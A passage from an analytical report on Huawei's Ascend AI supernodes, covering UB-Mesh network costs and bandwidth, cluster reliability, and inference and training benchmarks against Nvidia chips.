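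This layout carries most data a metre or so over cheap copper, and only a small part has to go further. Liao and colleagues compared it in simulation with a non-blocking network for the same 8,192 chips. The non-blocking network would make up 67 per cent of the system's total cost, against 20 per cent for UB-Mesh, which needs 98 per cent fewer large switches and 93 per cent fewer optical modules (the parts that turn electrical signals into light and back). Using the cheaper wiring inside the racks slowed training by 4 to 7 per cent, and using it between racks slowed training by less than 1 per cent more.

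If the simulation is right, losing 7 per cent of the speed to save most of the network is well worth it. Huawei checked its simulator against prototype hardware, but it used its own cost figures, and the models it tested had at most 32 experts.

Huawei's products also seem to differ from the paper. The racks of a UB-Mesh pod use electrical cables, which reach about 10 metres, but Xu said that optical links would connect all the cabinets of the Atlas 950. The next machine, built from 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, would have needed 48,000 ordinary optical modules, or nearly 12 per chip, which is too many for a design that saves 93 per cent of its optical modules. Huawei may well have kept the paper's layout in levels, since the Atlas 950 also has 64 chips per cabinet, but buyers are unlikely to get the full savings.

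### What 1 terabyte per second means

Huawei advertises a network speed of 2 terabytes per second for each Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks this counts both directions, which would make it 1 terabyte per second each way, slightly more than the 0.9 of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. However, the Ascend figure is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and how much of that reaches a distant chip depends on the links along the way and the other traffic on them. A Blackwell chip can send its full 0.9 terabytes per second to the rest of its rack no matter what the other chips are doing.

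The UB-Mesh paper describes a design in which each chip has 72 lanes, the basic units of its connection, with 16 lanes per chip allowed for traffic to other racks. If all the chips in a rack sent data to other racks at once, each would get roughly 16/72 of its full speed. For a chip with a full speed of 1 terabyte per second, that is about 220 gigabytes per second.

Even less bandwidth is available between pods. A rack has 1,024 outgoing lanes, and its six direct links to other racks use 128 each, or 768 in all. If the remaining 256 lanes go to the switches between pods, each chip gets four, which carry about 55 gigabytes per second. An Nvidia chip gets 100 gigabytes per second outside its rack.

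By this calculation, a chip would get about one-eighteenth of the advertised speed in the worst case. However, the Atlas 950 may have more capacity between pods than the calculation assumes, and chips rarely all send data to distant pods at the same moment. The routing system can also use longer paths when the shortest one is busy.

Comparing whole machines, Xu said the Atlas 950 has a total network speed of 16.3 petabytes per second (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), 62 times that of Nvidia's next rack. That is almost exactly 8,192 chips multiplied by 2 terabytes per second, so it is the sum of what the chips can send and receive. Nvidia's network can deliver its total speed between any chips in the rack, while Huawei's can come close to its total only if the traffic stays among neighbouring chips.

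Two measurements would show how good the network is, but Epoch AI notes that Huawei publishes neither. They are bisection bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass between two halves of the machine each second, and pairwise bandwidth, the speed between any two given chips. With the UB-Mesh proportions, the bisection bandwidth between four pods and the other four would be about 0.23 petabytes per second, compared with 4.1 for a non-blocking network.

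Uneven speed seems tolerable, at least for training. In Huawei's simulations, doubling the capacity between racks made training only 1.85 per cent faster, even on very long texts, where more of the heavy traffic leaves the rack. Google also builds systems of 9,216 of its own AI chips in which communication speed depends on where the chips are. Nvidia could do the same but has less reason to, because its chips are powerful enough that most heavy traffic can stay within a group of 72.

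Each model needs its own arrangement to keep the heavy traffic between neighbours. Liao and colleagues built a tool that lists the possible ways of dividing a job, estimates the communication overhead of each and picks the one with the least. A customer who has an unusual model, or who shares the machine with other customers, may get much lower performance than Huawei's benchmarks suggest.

### The machines that Huawei has built

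Huawei often announces the largest possible version of a supernode long before it sells one, which makes the sizes confusing.

| Machine | Most chips | Peak speed (EFLOPS) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3 (CloudMatrix 384) | 384 Ascend 910C | 0.3 in BF16 | More than 1,000 deployed by September 2026 |
| Atlas 950, as shown in July 2026 | 1,024 Ascend 950 | 1 in FP8 | Ascend 950 supernodes in commercial use, number not published |
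| Atlas 950, full version | 8,192 Ascend 950DT | 8 in FP8 | Planned for late 2026 |
| Ascend 960 supernode | 4,096 Ascend 960 | 8 in FP8 | Planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Atlas 960, as planned in 2025 | 15,488 Ascend 960 | 30 in FP8 | Planned for late 2027 |

Only the 384-chip machine has a long commercial record so far. A thousand full machines would hold 384,000 chips. That is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had made about 610,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of 2025. Some reports, including Wallstreetcn's *华为全联接大会* (2026), say the thousand machines use the newer Ascend 950. But a promotional account of the keynote that Caijing published says they use the 910C, and separately mentions that 950 supernodes are already in commercial use.

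Those newer machines seem to have no more than 1,024 chips. In September, Dong and Bai (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, that the maximum had risen from 1,024 chips in the previous generation to 4,096 in the Ascend 960 supernode. If Huawei had been selling the 8,192-chip version, the new machine would have been smaller than the one it replaced. The Ascend 950 system that Huawei prepared for an industry conference in Jinan in October also had 1,024 chips, in 16 cabinets, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). That is one pod in the UB-Mesh layout. The largest size in commercial use is therefore probably about 1,000 chips, and the switches that join eight pods are still unproven with customers.

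Even 1,024 chips is a large increase from 384, though computing power increases by less. The newer machine matches about 500 H100s in FP8. Wallstreetcn reports that it also has 256 terabytes of shared memory. Chips with 144 gigabytes each would supply only 147 terabytes, so the total must either include the processors' memory or be the amount the system can address.

Huawei's two descriptions of its Ascend 960 machine are harder to reconcile. In 2025 Xu planned an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets for the fourth quarter of 2027. A year later Huawei presented a supernode with only 4,096 of the same chips. Wallstreetcn reports that an air-cooled version will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the fourth.

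The chip is the same in both plans, at 2 PFLOPS in FP8, so 4,096 chips reach about 8 EFLOPS and 15,488 reach about 31. Huawei's new, smaller supernode matches the full Atlas 950 in computing power and memory with half as many chips. Huawei has not explained the change, and its September announcements do not show that it has cancelled the larger machine. The larger machine may still be the upper limit of the design, as 8,192 chips was for the Atlas 950 while customers bought smaller versions, so a cautious buyer would plan on 4,096 chips.

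A smaller supernode makes technical sense. Beyond a few thousand chips there is little heavy traffic left to bring inside, and every added level of the network brings more optical links. The Ascend 960 supernode also uses a new kind of optical part, which Huawei calls Hi-ONE. It turns electrical signals into light within a few centimetres of the chip, where ordinary modules sit at the edge of the server, and each one carries 7.2 terabits per second. Huawei needs 5,500 of them instead of 48,000 ordinary modules of 0.8 terabits. (The figure of 40,000 in TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) looks like a mistake, because 40,000 such modules would carry a fifth less data than the new parts.)

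### Joining supernodes into a cluster

Training the largest models takes more chips than any supernode has. In 2025 Huawei announced a cluster of 64 Atlas 950 supernodes, with 524,288 chips, for the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs this year, so nobody could fill the cluster yet. According to Caijing, the company's newer design can connect up to 512,000 chips through two layers of switches, and up to a million with a more complicated arrangement. These are the most chips the network can connect, and the largest cluster Huawei said it was deploying in September had 256,000.

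Customers can connect the supernodes with standard Ethernet equipment or with a version of UnifiedBus that runs over Ethernet. Xu recommended the second, which he said responds faster and needs fewer switches and optical modules.

Yang Chaobin, who runs Huawei's networking and computing business, said in September that UnifiedBus supernodes raise the share of peak performance used in a 100,000-chip cluster from 20 to 35 per cent, according to Li (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. That is 1.75 times as much, well below the 2.75 times David Wang gave at the same event for what appears to be the same kind of cluster.

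Yang's figure, unlike Wang's, is consistent with communication taking a little over 40 per cent of training time. The 2.75 figure may be a mistake, perhaps made by adding a 175 per cent ratio to the original 100 per cent. Even 1.75 would be a large gain, equivalent to adding 75,000 chips to a cluster of 100,000, though the baseline again appears to be eight-chip servers.

Liao and colleagues' UB-Mesh simulations gave more optimistic results for larger clusters. Each chip did at least 95 per cent as much work in a cluster of about 64,000 chips as in one of about 1,000. In some smaller clusters, adding chips increased the work each one did, because the software had more ways to divide the job. These results assume that every part is working, which is rarely true for long in a cluster of about 64,000 chips.

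### Failures and recovery

When a chip or link fails during training, the other chips usually have to wait while the operators find the fault, replace or bypass the part, and restart from the last saved copy of the model. The cluster loses whatever it computed after that copy was saved.

While training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours, according to its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. The individual chips were quite reliable, since this rate works out to one interruption for every 5.6 years that a single chip runs, even counting network and software failures.

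At the same rate, a larger cluster would fail more often in proportion to its size:

| Chips in the job | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 384 | 5.4 days |
| 1,024 | 2 days |
| 4,096 | 12 hours |
| 8,192 | 6 hours |
| 16,000 (Meta) | 3.1 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes |
| 256,000 | 12 minutes |

Weaker chips make interruptions more frequent because a cluster needs more of them. An Ascend 950 has half the FP8 speed of an H100, so matching Meta's cluster would take 32,000 of them. If they were as reliable as H100s, an interruption would come every hour and a half. That assumption is generous, because Huawei's chips and software are newer than Nvidia's were in 2024 and have had less use. To lose no more time to interruptions, a company that needs several times as many chips must make each one several times as reliable or recover several times as fast.

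Liao and colleagues at Huawei put a 65th chip in every rack as a spare, which adds less than 2 per cent to the chip count. When one of the other 64 fails, the spare replaces it and receives its traffic through a switch. The data takes slightly longer to arrive, but the job keeps its full number of chips. If a link fails, the system immediately notifies the chips that were using it so they can switch to another path.

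Optical links are the least reliable part of a large network. Xu said that copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, while optical links reach further but fail more often. Huawei's engineers estimate that in a conventional network for 8,192 chips, optical links would cause 574 of 633 failures a year. Xu said, without presenting test results, that the company had made them 100 times as reliable. He attributed this partly to finding a fault and switching to another path within about 100 nanoseconds, too quickly for the software running the job to detect.

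The paper also shows how much quick repairs matter. It defines availability as the share of time that a system is working:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair)

Huawei expects a UB-Mesh network of 8,192 chips to fail every 98.5 hours, compared with every 13.8 hours for the conventional one. If repairs take 75 minutes, the average in Huawei's existing systems, the network would be available 98.8 per cent of the time. Huawei's monitoring tools are supposed to find a fault within 10 minutes and move the job within another three, which would raise availability to 99.78 per cent.

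These estimates cover only network failures. Chips, memory and software also fail, and at Meta's overall rate a machine with 8,192 chips would be interrupted every six hours. It would then be available 83 per cent of the time if each repair took 75 minutes, and 97 per cent if each took 13 minutes. The shorter repairs would add as much usable computing capacity as adding one chip for every six in the machine.

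According to Caijing, Huawei gives the Ascend 960 supernode an availability of 99.8 per cent and says the time it runs without failure has doubled. The doubling is believable, since the new optical parts replace nearly nine times as many modules, each of which could fail. The 99.8 per cent is harder to interpret, because at Meta's rate of failure a machine with 4,096 chips would have to recover from each failure in about a minute and a half to reach it. Huawei may be counting only failures that take down the whole supernode, or its spare chips and automatic switching may keep most smaller failures from interrupting work. The machine is not yet on sale, so the figure is either a design target or the result of tests that Huawei has not described.

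Availability also falls when many supernodes share a job. If 25 supernodes each work 99.8 per cent of the time and fail independently, all 25 are working at once 95 per cent of the time. With 63, enough for about 256,000 chips, the share falls to 88 per cent. Operators would need whole spare supernodes, or software that can carry on training while one is missing. Failures disrupt inference much less, because separate groups of chips answer separate requests.

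### Other Chinese supernodes

Huawei has the largest supernodes in China, but most of its rivals now sell or plan smaller ones. Alibaba's has 128 chips, and Baidu was planning one with 256. Both companies design their own AI chips and run large cloud businesses, so they can build a machine around the models they serve. Their supernodes are closer in size to Nvidia's, which has 72 chips, than to Huawei's, which have thousands. The smaller size keeps the network simpler and limits how much a single failure can disrupt.

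Almost every major Chinese computing company at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 showed a supernode, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). The server maker Sugon presented the Dawning 8000, which the newspaper calls China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI chips. Lenovo offers systems that accept chips from several makers, in groups of eight, 16 or a full supernode. Its server chief, Zhou Tao, said its supernode was over 30 per cent more efficient than traditional servers. Huawei reports a much larger gain for its own supernode, but Zhou did not give the size of Lenovo's system or the job it ran.

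Gao Linli, a senior vice-president of the chipmaker Moore Threads, told China Daily that it is impractical for developers to learn a different set of software tools for each company's chips. The industry wants code that runs on all of them but does not have it yet. A company that cannot get enough Ascend chips for a cluster therefore cannot easily make up the shortfall with another maker's.

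## How well the clusters run finished AI models

A large pool of weak chips suits inference, which means running finished models, better than training. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working on one task. For inference, a company can divide requests among many separate groups of chips and add groups as demand grows, without making any group bigger. Each group still has to respond quickly, and the number of chips this takes depends on whether they are processing requests or generating answers.

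### What limits each stage

For every token, a chip does two operations with each parameter it uses, a multiplication and an addition. At 8 bits, a parameter takes up one byte. The Ascend 950DT can read 4 trillion bytes per second and do 1,000 trillion operations, so it has time for 250 operations per byte, enough for 125 tokens. If it uses each parameter on fewer tokens than that before fetching the next, its arithmetic units wait for memory. If it uses each one on more, arithmetic sets the pace. In general, at 8 bits:

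tokens needed per parameter read = peak speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

| Chip | 8-bit speed (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Tokens needed to keep the arithmetic busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 1.5 | 3.2 | 234 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 | 1.6 | 313 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 4 | 125 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2 | 3.4 | 294 |
| Nvidia Blackwell chip in the GB200 | 5 | 8 | 313 |

(The 910C's speed is for 8-bit whole numbers, or INT8, because it lacks FP8.)

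Prefill passes these thresholds easily, since a single request often has thousands of tokens. In decode, each user normally adds one token at a time, so a chip must serve more than a hundred users at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. Batching users this way is the main way to lower the cost of decode.

Batching does not help with reading the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that the model keeps for each user's text so far and reads again for every new token. The cache grows with the text, so long conversations slow each step and fill the memory, which limits how many users a chip can serve.

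### Spreading the experts over many chips

Mixture-of-experts models make batching harder because they scatter users' tokens among many experts. DeepSeek's R1 sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in a layer, so each expert receives only one token in 32 on average. Expert parallelism gives each expert more tokens by combining the users of many chips into one large batch. The table compares R1 on an ordinary eight-chip server and on 160 chips, assuming 97 users per chip and one byte per parameter.

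| | 8 chips | 160 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the batch | 776 | 15,520 |
| Tokens reaching each expert per step | 24 | 485 |
| Experts on each chip, per layer | 32 | 2 |
| Memory for experts on each chip | about 84 gigabytes | about 5 gigabytes |

With 160 chips, each chip reads a sixteenth as many experts per step, applies each one to 20 times as many tokens, and has almost 80 gigabytes more memory for users' KV caches.

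The drawback is that the chips must exchange a very large number of small messages. R1 has experts in 58 of its layers. In each, the chips send every token to eight experts and collect eight results, which makes more than 900 messages per token, and the next layer cannot start until the last result arrives. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) calculate from DeepSeek's own figures that, with one of its newer models, a simple program would spend close to half of its time in the expert layers sending out tokens and collecting results.

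Engineers hide much of that time by splitting the batch, so that the chips send one part while computing with another. The Ascend 950 also has a separate engine for communication, which leaves its arithmetic units free. The whole group still needs a fast network. In tests of DeepSeek's V4, Shan and colleagues attribute the lead of Nvidia's GB300 system to its 72-chip racks, which keep messages between chips on fast links. Groups built from eight-chip servers send many of these messages over a slower network. The need for fast links is the best argument for using supernodes for inference, but it supports groups of dozens or a few hundred chips, not thousands.

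### Huawei's test with DeepSeek-R1

CloudMatrix 384 has nearly the same network speed between any two chips, which expert parallelism needs. In 2025 Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that sells access to AI models, tested it with R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. Zuo and colleagues describe the software, CloudMatrix-Infer, which divides the machine into separate pools for prefill, decode and caching. Because all the chips share the cache, the scheduler can send a request to any free chip.

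For decode, the engineers spread R1 over 320 dies (160 chips) and put one expert per layer on each die. That left 64 dies for duplicate experts. They also stored the model's numbers in INT8 and found that its accuracy on 16 benchmarks was comparable to that of DeepSeek's official service.

In prefill, each chip processed 6,688 tokens per second, with requests of about 4,000 tokens. In decode, each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second while every user received a token at least every 50 milliseconds. When the engineers tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, making answers 3.3 times as fast, each chip generated only 538 tokens per second. Multiplying each rate by the time per token gives about 97 users per chip at the 50-millisecond limit and eight at the 15-millisecond limit, or about a twelfth as many.

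Zuo and colleagues say these results show higher efficiency than those published for Nvidia's H100 and H800, the version of the H100 made for China. They measure efficiency as tokens per second divided by the chip's theoretical speed in TFLOPS (trillion operations per second). The Ascend scored 4.45 in prefill and 1.29 in decode, which implies a theoretical speed of about 1,500 TFLOPS, compared with nearly 2,000 for an H100. An H100 generating 2,400 tokens per second in decode would score only 1.2, below the Ascend, despite generating almost a quarter more tokens.

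The measure especially favours the Ascend in decode, where memory usually matters more than arithmetic. The 910C has three-quarters of the H100's arithmetic speed but 94 per cent of its memory bandwidth, so dividing by arithmetic speed makes good memory look like efficient software. Customers pay for chips and electricity, but the reported lead does not establish that the Ascend is ahead per chip, per watt or per yuan. The test does establish that Huawei's network can handle expert parallelism at this scale, although Huawei and its partner ran the test themselves and used texts much shorter than those people now give to AI models.

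### One chip for reading and one for writing

CloudMatrix-Infer used the same chip for both stages, prefill and decode. Huawei later designed a separate version of the Ascend 950 for each, the 950PR and the 950DT. According to Shan and colleagues, PR stands for "prefill and recommendation" and DT for "decode and training".

The division follows from the thresholds in the first table. A 950PR needs 313 tokens for each parameter it reads, which prefill can supply, so its slow memory slows it little there. In decode with a small batch, it would generate tokens only 40 per cent as fast as a 950DT. Huawei therefore keeps its fastest memory, which is scarce, for the decode chips. Separate pools also stop one user's long request from interrupting the answers to everyone else, and the operator can change the ratio between the pools as demand shifts. However, the network has to carry each user's KV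 cache from the prefill pool to the decode pool.

Huawei advertises the 950PR as about 2.87 times as fast at inference as Nvidia's H20 (Uko, 2026, *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*). The claim is plausible for prefill, since the 950PR has more than three times the H20's FP8 speed. It is very unlikely to hold for decode with small batches, because the H20 reads memory at 4 terabytes per second, two and a half times as fast as the 950PR.

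The names 950PR and 950DT also cover many variants, with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory, according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026). Shan and Patel think that only some of the dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, and that Huawei pairs weaker memory with weaker dies to sell both. Performance figures for "the Ascend 950" may therefore not apply to the chips a particular customer receives.

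### DeepSeek's live service

DeepSeek has provided the best evidence so far about the 950DT. On 20 October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software behind its large-scale services, for Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). At the start of December it added the code it uses in production on Ascend chips, with figures from its live service.

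The service runs V4.1 Flash, from DeepSeek's smaller line of models. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that requests averaged 98,440 tokens (*DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码*, 2026). The median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received 137.9 tokens per second, much faster than anyone can read. Faisal adds that the figures cover two hours on 1 December, so they do not show how the service performs over weeks (*DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, 2026).

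Caching accounts for much of the short wait. In a long conversation or a task for an AI agent, most of each request repeats earlier text, and DeepSeek found 97.2 per cent of the input already in its cache. Only about 2,800 tokens of an average request were new. Each chip processed 26,030 new tokens per second, so a single chip would need about a tenth of a second for them, compared with almost four seconds for the whole request without the cache. DeepSeek also gives a prefill speed of 929,600 tokens per second per chip, but that figure mostly reflects caching, because it is 26,030 divided by 0.028, the share of tokens that were new.

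High cache rates reduce the work in prefill but leave decode almost unchanged. This is awkward for Huawei, which can make chips for prefill without the best memory. DeepSeek's published figures come from the 950DT in both stages. If other customers' requests are as repetitive as DeepSeek's, they will want more 950DTs for each 950PR than Huawei might have expected.

The service earned about 118 yuan in revenue per chip per hour at off-peak prices, before any costs, according to Chu (2026) in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. The cache raises this figure too, because customers also pay for repeated text.

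Outsiders cannot fully repeat these results with the released code. Zhong Xinlong, of the CCID research institute in Beijing, told Science and Technology Daily (*DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速*, 2026) that DeepSeek had not released everything a complete service needs, including all of the shared cache and the system that balances work between groups of chips. Zhong also said that even if Chinese chips don't match Nvidia's, using them for more of the inference would let companies keep their best foreign chips for training.

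### The same model on Huawei and Nvidia chips

DeepSeek also published charts of the same model running on the 950DT and on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. They are the closest to a fair comparison that anyone has published. Both sets of chips used 64-way expert parallelism in decode, with texts of 130,000 tokens and the same software settings. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article by a pseudonymous contributor to the Chinese technology site TMTPost, gives values read off the charts, so they may be wrong by a few per cent.

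The B200's rated FP8 speed is 5.6 times that of these 950DTs, and its rated memory bandwidth is twice theirs. The contributor lists the 950DT at 804 TFLOPS, about a fifth less than Huawei announced, which fits what Shan and Patel found about weaker variants.

In prefill, the Ascend 950DT processed 29,900 to 31,900 tokens per second and the B200 79,500 to 87,500. The Ascend was about 37 per cent as fast with only 18 per cent of the B200's theoretical speed, so it used about twice as large a share of its peak. TMTPost's contributor thinks DeepSeek left part of the B200's speed unused because it chose settings that keep waits short and communication low. The live service's 26,030 tokens per second is not far below the chart's figures for the Ascend, which makes them more credible.

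The decode results depend heavily on how many users each chip is serving. The speeds per user below are the chip's total speed divided by its number of users.

| Users per chip | 950DT, tokens per second | Per user | B200, tokens per second | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 338 | 2,900 | 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 294 | 5,600 | 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 213 | 10,500 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 131 | 17,900 | 280 |
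| 128 | 9,150 | 71 | 23,800 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 39 | 27,600 | 108 |

The Ascend 950DT reaches 93 per cent of the B200's speed with eight users per chip, but only 36 per cent with 256. The contributor concludes that how far the Ascend lags depends on the number of users, and estimates from the speed of DeepSeek's live service that it has about 64 users per chip. At that number, the Ascend reaches 47 per cent of the B200's speed.

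Comparing the chips at the same number of users understates the Ascend 950DT's disadvantage. An operator usually decides how fast the answers should be, then puts as many users on each chip as that speed allows. At about 330 tokens per second per user, a 950DT can serve eight people and a B200 can serve 32. At 131 tokens per second, close to the speed of DeepSeek's live service, the 950DT serves 64, and interpolation suggests that the B200 would serve about 200. For the same quality of service, replacing one B200 takes three to four 950DTs in decode and just under three in prefill.

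That gap is much smaller than the 5.6 times on paper, but larger than memory bandwidth alone would explain. The difference in arithmetic capacity is probably the reason. DeepSeek's software predicts three tokens ahead and checks them in a single pass, so each user adds four tokens to every step instead of one. Shan and colleagues note that this technique uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle waiting for memory, and that it helps less in large batches. The 950DT has less spare arithmetic capacity, and its output grows by only 18 per cent between 64 and 256 users, while the B200's grows by 54 per cent.

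More communication would not necessarily help. DeepSeek found that spreading the experts over 64 chips gave better results than over eight at every point it tested, but it warns in its documentation that once memory bandwidth stops being the bottleneck, a wider spread only adds delays.

The B200 figures may also understate what Nvidia can offer. If DeepSeek's B200s were in eight-chip servers, many of their messages crossed a slower network, and Nvidia's 72-chip racks would do better. DeepSeek also has an interest in the result. It cannot buy all the Nvidia chips it needs, and Shan and Patel write that in its relationship with Huawei, each company "supplies exactly what the other lacks". But a company trying to advertise Huawei's chip would be unlikely to publish charts in which it does worse at every point.

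### MiniMax M4 on the Ascend 950DT

The most striking claim for the 950DT came on 3 December, when MiniMax released M4, a much larger model. It has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). Even at one byte per parameter, storing the model takes at least twenty 950DTs.

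Each 950DT generated 1,589 tokens per second while each user received 100 per second, so it served about 16 users at once. Xinhua Daily Telegraph, in *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026), reports that this is three times the output of Kimi K3.1, a rival Chinese model, on Nvidia's GB300, although the 950DT has half the memory and 13 per cent of the arithmetic speed. The Nvidia figure comes from SemiAnalysis. Downing (2026), in *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4*, says more modestly that the result matches rival models on the GB300 in tokens per chip.

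Either version of the comparison changes both the model and the chip. DeepSeek's charts allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes. At about 100 tokens per second per user, a 950DT running V4.1 Flash generates roughly a third as many tokens as a B200. If the same ratio held here, M4's design and software would have to be about nine times as efficient as Kimi K3.1's to give a threefold lead, or three times as efficient to match it. The GB300 is faster than the B200, so the true factor is probably higher. MiniMax's comparison does not include a test of M4 on a GB300, which would settle the question.

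Most of M4's savings in computation come from how it handles long texts. In ordinary attention, the chip reads the entire KV cache to relate each new token to earlier ones. M4 uses sparse attention, which uses only the most relevant parts of the cache. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said only about 0.2 per cent of the data enters the calculation. For a text of a million tokens, that would be about 2,000 tokens. The new method needs about a quarter as much cache per token as MiniMax's previous one, and in tests of the attention step alone it was 4.48 times as fast in prefill and eight times as fast in decode. The speedup for a whole model is smaller because the model also has to run its experts.

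Since M4 reads so little of the cache at any moment, most of it need not be in fast memory. MiniMax moves older parts to solid-state drives, the kind of storage found in laptops, and keeps an index and the most frequently used parts in HBM. Drives are normally far too slow for this, so MiniMax's software, MFlashKV, selects the parts it needs two layers in advance and fetches them while the chip is still computing (Yang, 2026, *MiniMax 开源 MFlashKV*).

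MiniMax found that users received tokens just as quickly with the drives as with the whole cache in fast memory. The drives let each chip serve more people at once, which raises its total output. The financial news outlet Yicai reports in *MiniMax开源 MFlashKV* (2026) that the drives also cut the cost by about 99.4 per cent, though this figure appears to cover only storing the cache, not running the whole model.

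Yan said that M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. He did not define efficiency, but Huawei's chips cannot have improved nearly that much in that time, so nearly all of the gain must have come from MiniMax's engineers. Yan attributed the redesign to a shortage of computing power and gave M4 only 50 out of 100 for the same reason.

A company with GB300s could also use sparse attention and solid-state drives, and would then probably be well ahead again. But the techniques help Huawei's customers more in one respect, because they reduce the need for HBM, which those customers find hardest to get. M4 also runs on Alibaba's M890 chip, so the approach is not tied to Huawei.

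### Tests by other parties

There is less independent evidence. Shan and colleagues examined a recording of a small version of DeepSeek's V4 running on 16 Ascend processors and found that Huawei's software overlapped computing and communication well. They were most impressed that when V4 appeared in April 2026, only Nvidia's and Huawei's software ran it properly on the first day. AMD's MI355X chip at first produced one or two tokens per second per user, and took about a month of work to become more than 100 times as fast. A year earlier, only Nvidia's software had been ready for a new DeepSeek model. At least for popular Chinese models, Huawei's CANN software is no longer as far behind as its reputation suggests.

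In June, Shan and colleagues promised an "apples to apples comparison" of Huawei's chips with Nvidia's H200 and B200. Shan and Patel's October article instead tests the parts of a single 950PR, such as the time its cores take to fetch data from memory. These measurements are useful for programmers, but they don't show how many users a cluster can serve.

*DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)* describes how Alauda, which sells software for running AI models, ran V4 Flash on 16 older Ascend 910B3 chips in two servers. The tests show that a customer without Huawei's engineers can get a recent model working on older Ascends. They went up to only 32 simultaneous requests, or two per chip, which is far below the batch sizes at which inference becomes cheap.

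## Whether the clusters can train leading AI models

A model that runs well on Huawei's chips may still have been trained on a cluster of Nvidia chips. Shen wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (June 2026) that no top Chinese model was known to have gone through pre-training, the longest and hardest stage of training, on Chinese chips. Several companies have since reported finishing pre-training on Chinese chips, though not yet with a model that most people would rank first.

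### Why training is harder

Training repeats the same step many times. The chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions were, work backwards to find how each parameter should change, exchange these adjustments and update the parameters. Huawei's Pangu Ultra needed about 1.7 million steps, and each took 8,192 chips roughly four seconds. In every step, the chips have to wait for the slowest one, and a single failure can stop all of them.

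Training also requires more of the software than inference does. Inference only runs each operation forwards, while training needs a backward version too. Both versions must be accurate enough that small errors do not build up over a million steps. A laboratory that invents a new kind of attention therefore has to write both versions for its chips and make them fast. For Nvidia's chips, somebody has often done much of this work already.

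Pre-training starts with random parameters and teaches a model general patterns from trillions of tokens. Post-training teaches the pre-trained model to follow instructions, reason and use tools, and needs far less text. In one common form, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and is adjusted according to their scores, so much of the work is inference. Success in post-training is therefore weaker evidence that a cluster can produce a leading model from scratch.

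The table sorts the main attempts by stage. A dash means that the accounts discussed below give no figure.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Chips | Stage on Chinese chips | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 135 billion | 8,192 Ascends | Pre-training and post-training | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascends | Pre-training and post-training | Huawei |
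| DeepSeek R2 | 2025 | – | Ascends | Attempt failed | Unnamed sources |
| GLM-Image | January 2026 | About 16 billion | Ascends | All, but starting from an existing language model | Zhipu |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Post-training only | Shenzhen government |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | – | 50,000, maker not named | Pre-training and post-training | State press |
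| Xing4.1-Preview | November 2026 | 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Pre-training, and reportedly the rest | China Telecom |
| DeepSeek V5 | Planned | – | Ascends | Not known to have begun | Unnamed sources |

### Huawei's own models

Huawei's Pangu team described one large run in detail in *Pangu Ultra* (2025). The team trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model that uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token, on 13.2 trillion tokens and reached 52 per cent of the Ascend chips' peak speed. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for the largest Llama 3.1 model on H100s. The higher percentage does not make the Ascend the better chip. The memory and network do not have to supply data as fast to a slower chip, so it is easier to keep busy.

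Huawei did this without a supernode. The chips sat in ordinary eight-chip servers, with links between servers that carried only 25 gigabytes per second per chip. The team kept the heaviest traffic inside each server and used pipeline parallelism between servers. The drawback of a pipeline is that the chips with later layers stand idle while it fills, and those with earlier layers while it empties:

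idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + batches in the pipeline)

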